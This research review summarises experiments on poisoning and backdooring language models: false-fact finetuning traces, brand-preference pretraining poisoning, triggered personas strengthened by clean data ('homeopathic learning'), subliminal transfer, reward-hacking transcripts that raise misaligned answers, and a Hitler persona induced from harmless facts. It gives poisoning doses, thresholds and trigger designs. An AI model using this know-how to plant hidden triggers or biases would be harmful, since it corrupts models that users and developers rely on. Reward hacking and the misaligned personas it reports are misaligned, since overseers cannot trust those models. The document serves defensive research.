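In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 40,000 synthetic documents that asserted a false fact, for example about baking cakes. They repeated the training with the same number of synthetic documents but mixed in up to 80,000 unrelated web pages, which reduced the synthetic documents' share of the training data from 100% to as little as 33%.

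When the web pages were left out, training left a trace in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated text and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. When they added a multiple of this difference to a model's activations during a chat, the model produced text like the training documents. For example, one model began describing a method for baking cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

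Adding only 4,000 web pages greatly reduced the trace, and with 80,000 it had almost disappeared by this test. Belief in the false facts also declined, much more in Llama 3.2 1B than in Qwen3 1.7B or Gemma 3 1B. Both dose rules for traits predict that unrelated text has no effect. This is roughly true of belief in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, but not of the trace.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its prediction error by favouring words about baking everywhere. When web pages are mixed in, this bias increases the model's error on those pages. Hu, Wright and colleagues apparently mixed in no ordinary text, so their models may have had a similar bias towards talk of reward. That could help explain why even the anti-hacking documents increased reward-seeking reasoning, but it can't explain why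 the two corpora had opposite effects on cheating.

### Brand preferences at three shares

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a preference that needs no trigger. They pretrained models on web text plus 40 short question-and-answer pairs that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In each run, they repeated the pairs until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the biased text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

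Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on more biased text when it made up the same share of the data. The table gives the increase in percentage points, with the approximate number of biased tokens in brackets.

| Parameters | Share 0.001% | Share 0.01% | Share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
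| 150 million | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1 million) | 19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.8 million) | 20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

The number of biased tokens predicts the effect better than their share does. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the effect nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on somewhat under 300,000 biased tokens, and they showed similar increases of 9.5 and 11.1 points. At 0.1%, the effect hardly varies with model size, probably because it has reached its maximum.

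The design still can't separate the effect of the number of biased tokens from the effect of their share of the training data. Within one model size, the two rise together. Larger models were trained on more text but also differ in their capacity to learn, so a larger model might gain more from each biased token while the additional web text dilutes the effect. One pair of results also fits poorly with the idea that only the number of biased tokens matters. The 150-million-parameter model gained 16.0 points from about 600,000 biased tokens, while the largest model gained only 11.2 from about 520,000. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to train models of one size on corpora of several sizes, as Souly and colleagues did for a backdoor.

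The preference was also much less durable than its strength in the base models suggests. Graf and colleagues trained all the models on ordinary chat and safety dialogues that contained no biased text. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. When the biased text had no labels marking it as dialogue, the effect in the largest base model was about as strong, but chat training removed it completely.

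### Contrary text about the same facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models using only texts about 52 well-known facts. Some texts gave the correct answer (the capital of France is Paris), and the others gave a plausible false one (Marseille). So all the ordinary data in this experiment contradicted the false claims.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or all of them were. Typically, another 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. If we assume this figure was always 30% and exclude those answers, the false answer makes up about 7% to 13% of the rest when 10% of the texts were false, and about 39% to 47% when half were.

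These figures are close to what the frequency rule predicts. Under the evidence rule, equal numbers of true and false texts should cancel out and leave the models with what they knew before, unless the false texts carry more weight. However, each run had the same number of training steps, so a higher share of false texts also meant more false texts and fewer true ones.

During training, the proportion of facts for which a model preferred the false answer stayed level for long periods and then rose quickly. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Churina and colleagues count a fact as changed when the false answer becomes more likely than the true one, so a gradual change in probabilities can look sudden for a single fact. A sudden rise across the whole set means many facts passed this point at about the same time.

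### When ordinary answers are contrary evidence

A trait can be far easier to dilute when the training data carries only a faint signal of it. In subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and have it write lists of numbers. A student model that starts from the same weights and trains on the lists can pick up the preference, although no list mentions it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Schrodi and colleagues, who nearly eliminated this transfer by taking 25% of the data from a teacher without the preference. Under the frequency rule, the transfer would have fallen by only about a quarter. Documents that state a trait in words give a much clearer signal, so they may be harder to dilute.

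Clarke and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on an assistant's general character. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of varied questions, most of them unrelated to finance. When they added 30,000 general instructions with the original model's own answers, the risky examples' share of the data fell from 100% to 4.8%, though their number stayed the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell to between 3% and 6%, close to the original model's rate of 4.8%, so the effect had essentially disappeared.

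The trait in question is how the Assistant behaves in any conversation, so general instructions are relevant to it even though they look unrelated to financial advice. Every ordinary answer shows the Assistant behaving well, which is evidence against a trait this broad. Almost any chat data would therefore dilute such a trait, which is compatible with both dose rules.

A trigger protected the behaviour from this dilution. In another pair of runs with 1,500 risky examples and 30,000 general instructions, the risky examples had a system prompt telling the model to be evil. The trained model gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with this prompt and only 3% to 5% without it. The instruction to be evil could explain some of the difference. But the difference was also large in runs with 6,000 risky examples and a meaningless deployment code instead of the prompt, where the rates were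 39% to 44% with the code and at most 3.6% without it.

The comparison at 1,500 examples used only two runs per condition, and the examples demonstrate bad advice rather than describe an AI system. It is still unusually direct evidence that the same amount of ordinary data can weaken a trait while leaving a triggered behaviour intact.

### Archaic bird names

In the main experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data makes a triggered behaviour appear where there was almost none before. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

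In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked for a bird species. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects too. The effect was much weaker in open models.

Clarke and colleagues used the same 208 archaic names, but put "Michael:" in front of each request. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it showed the nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to general questions from Michael, such as which inventions will change everyday life. The researchers then added 20,000 clean examples, in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name that is still in use, taken from the same book. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma, while the rate for James and Alice stayed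 at or below about 6%.

The archaic examples fell from 100% of the data to 2.9%, but their effect became several times stronger. A rule based on share predicts a weaker effect. The frequency and evidence rules don't predict an increase either, since every example with Michael's name already had an archaic answer before the researchers added any clean data.

The percentages probably overstate how often the models adopted a full persona. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked 220 of those it had marked as nineteenth-century. The main human rater found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them, while many of the others contained only archaic fragments. If the same rate applied to the 71.9%, about 40% of the answers would show a coherent persona. A second, stricter rater accepted an even smaller share in a smaller sample. The contrast between Michael and the other names remains,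 because the fragments also appeared only for Michael.

### Numbers, reward hacks and handwritten digits

The effect also appears with subliminal learning. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered Michael in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English.

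Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and 100,000 German-teacher lists without clean data gave at most 4%. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mixture, the rate was highest when 30% of the lists came from the German teacher and was 0% at both extremes.

The experiment closest to safety training used reward-hacking transcripts with a system prompt that told the model only to pass the grading script. Like the prompts in Jose and Stastny's work, this prompt is meant to stop the hacking from spreading into general misalignment. Training Qwen3-8B on these transcripts alone raised its rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. The rate reached 15.7% when the transcripts made up only 20% of the data and the rest were the model's own answers to similar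 tasks under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. All the training runs used 970 examples and the same number of steps. A developer who tested only the reward-hacking examples would have seen just the small increase.

In an experiment with a small image classifier, clean data weakened a trained behaviour on some inputs and strengthened it on others. Clarke and colleagues trained the classifier to label the handwritten digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner. It also labelled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch as 7. Adding correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data removed this error, but raised the rate at which the classifier mistook other digits with the patch for a 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%, although it had never seen those digits mislabelled.

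### What kind of clean data, and how many poisoned examples

Clean data brought out the persona most when it closely matched the poisoned examples. One bird experiment mixed 200 archaic examples with 4,800 clean ones. When the clean answers were the modern names of the same birds, the persona rate was 60% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Gemma. When they were the names of other birds, the rates were between 32% and 46%. General instructions did not bring out the persona at all.

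They also failed completely in the experiment with German. But when the researchers replaced half of the clean lists with general instructions, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Unrelated data therefore weakened the effect but did not eliminate it, as long as some matched data remained. Removing the users' names from all the examples reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings the researchers tried.

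Clean data can't make up for a lack of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, the rate of German answers depended on the number of lists from the German teacher:

| Lists from the German teacher | German answers to Michael at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The apparent count threshold also depends on the density of the poisoned examples. The model processed 128 examples per update, so with 500 poisoned lists, fewer than half of the updates contained any. With 500 poisoned lists and smaller batches of 16, 32 or 64, the rate was 0% in every run. Adding even more clean lists also weakened the effect at this dose. With 1,500 poisoned lists, peak rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones. More clean data therefore helps only up to a point, and the share of poisoned examples matters again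 when they are very sparse.

### A formula for the contrast

To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues use a simple statistical model called ridge regression, which fits data while keeping its coefficients small. Every poisoned example contains two features that could explain the trait: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, the name Michael. The formula gives the fraction *L* of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger:

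*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n_p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n_c*))

Here *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n_c* is the number of clean ones. *q* measures how well the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. When *q* is 0.1, 100,000 clean examples have the same effect as 10,000 clean examples of the same task.

The constants *a* and *c* represent the pull towards the original model. They act like extra training examples without the trait, where *a* is the number containing only the task and *c* is the number containing only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the whole format of a request is a stronger feature than one name. Without clean data, the model therefore learns to link the trait to the task more easily than to the trigger.

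The three terms in the denominator show how the trait is divided. For every unit of the trait attributed to the trigger, *c*/*n_p* units remain unlearned and *c*/(*a* + *q* *n_c*) units are attributed to the task. More poisoned examples reduce the unlearned part, and more matched clean examples reduce the task's part. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, with perfectly matched clean data.

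| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the trigger (*L*) | Attributed to the task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 250 | 0 | 3% | 81% | 16% |
| 250 | 100,000 | 14% | less than 1% | 86% |

With 5,000 poisoned examples, clean data raises *L* from 0.03 to 0.76. With 250, *L* reaches only 0.14, and more clean data can't raise it noticeably further, because *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n_p*). This ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, *n_p*, not their share of the data. The researchers assume that the percentage of answers showing the trait rises with *L*, but *L* is not itself that percentage.

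The formula applies to chat questions that contain the trigger but not the task. For a prompt that contains the task but not the trigger, the same arithmetic predicts that clean data weakens the trait, because the part attributed to the task falls from 96% to 1%. This matches the classifier result, in which the classifier stopped mislabelling digits without a patch.

Measurements inside the models support the explanation. A student trained only on lists from the German teacher never answered in German, but its activations shifted slightly towards German whether or not the prompt named Michael. In the student that also trained on clean lists, the shift was about six times as large as in the first student when the prompt named Michael, and a little over half as large when it gave another name.

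### Where the formula fails

Two results conflict with the formula, which predicts that poisoned examples alone are never enough and that more examples of both kinds strengthen the effect. Without any clean data, 50,000 lists from the German teacher sometimes made Gemma answer Michael in German, and 200,000 did so every time. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned lists and 95,257 clean ones gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%.

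The training method also matters, but the formula does not account for it. Like Slocum and colleagues, Clarke and colleagues mostly trained adapters. When they instead trained all of Gemma's weights, the model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs, but later stopped completely in six. With a simpler training algorithm, it never learned to do so.

The language models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments involved pretraining. The poisoned examples are requests with answers, not descriptions of an AI system. The results show that clean data can strengthen a triggered effect, but not how often this happens in the training of commercial models.

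### Ninety facts about a person

Clean data can restrict a persona to a trigger, even when the poisoned examples alone would make it appear without one. Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 90 examples that together point to one persona, along with 3,000 harmless examples written by the model itself. The 90 examples made up 2.9% of the data, and the persona appeared only when the trigger was present. After training on the 90 examples alone, it also appeared without the trigger.

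In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced a similar effect without any training. They filled the prompt with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, each harmless on its own, such as a birthplace near the German border. With about six of these facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it almost always did. The rate followed the S-shaped curve expected if each fact added a fixed amount of evidence.

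The researchers then put tags around these facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers in which an AI says, for example, that it has no birthplace. The model adopted the persona when the test question had tags, but behaved more like a normal assistant without them. When the researchers moved the tags to the AI answers, the pattern reversed.

GPT-4.1 was also fine-tuned on 90 tagged facts and its own ordinary answers, then given contrary answers in the prompt to try to undo the resulting Hitler persona. Tagged contrary answers reduced how often the model identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while untagged ones raised it to 72%. The rise resembles homeopathic learning, but each rate comes from about 100 answers, so it could be chance. The fall to 0% is much clearer, and shows that contrary text has to include the tag to weaken a persona that the tag triggers.

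Putting examples in a prompt does not always have the same effect as training on them. The bird names had no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can evoke only personas that pretraining texts describe well. In reply to a reader, they agreed that personas evoked by a prompt are largely role-play, because the models often recognise what the user wants. Their early experiments suggest that this is less true of fine-tuned personas.

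### Could a model's own name be the trigger?

If a name like Michael can work as a trigger, perhaps a model's own name can too. Documents saying that Claude cheats would then serve as the poisoned examples, and similar documents about other AI systems that don't cheat would serve as the closely matched clean data. As the web fills with text about other systems, that text would help a model attribute the cheating to Claude in particular rather than dilute the claim, and the effect would grow stronger on prompts that identify the model as Claude. Honest reports about Claude itself would still weaken the effect.

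None of these experiments tests this hypothesis. Qwen3-32B made more of the described errors when the prompt called it Qwen3, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but the researchers added only unrelated web pages and didn't vary the amount.

The effect may also be smaller with descriptions. Nothing in a request for a bird species indicates that Michael's name matters, so the model needs contrasting examples to learn that it does. The sentence "Claude cheats" already connects the trait to the name, so contrasting examples add less.

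If the hypothesis is right, the distinction between a trait and a backdoor would matter much less in practice for a model whose system prompt always states its name. The trigger would be present in every conversation, so users would see the behaviour as part of the model's general character. The behaviour might also spread to models with similar names. Clarke and colleagues didn't test names close to Michael, but in the reward-hacking experiment a system prompt that resembled the original produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the original. Documents about one version of Claude could therefore affect a later version.

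Researchers could train a model on a fixed set of, say, 5,000 documents about flattery by the invented assistant Alba, and add 100,000 texts of one kind at a time: recipes, reviews that call other named assistants frank, or reviews that call Alba itself frank. They would then measure flattery with the model identified as Alba, as another assistant, and with no identity given. If the name works as a trigger, the reviews of other assistants should increase flattery in the model identified as Alba and reduce it in the other two conditions. If those reviews reduce flattery even under Alba's name, the model is treating all AI assistants as one context, and text about other assistants can weaken the effect of the documents about Alba.
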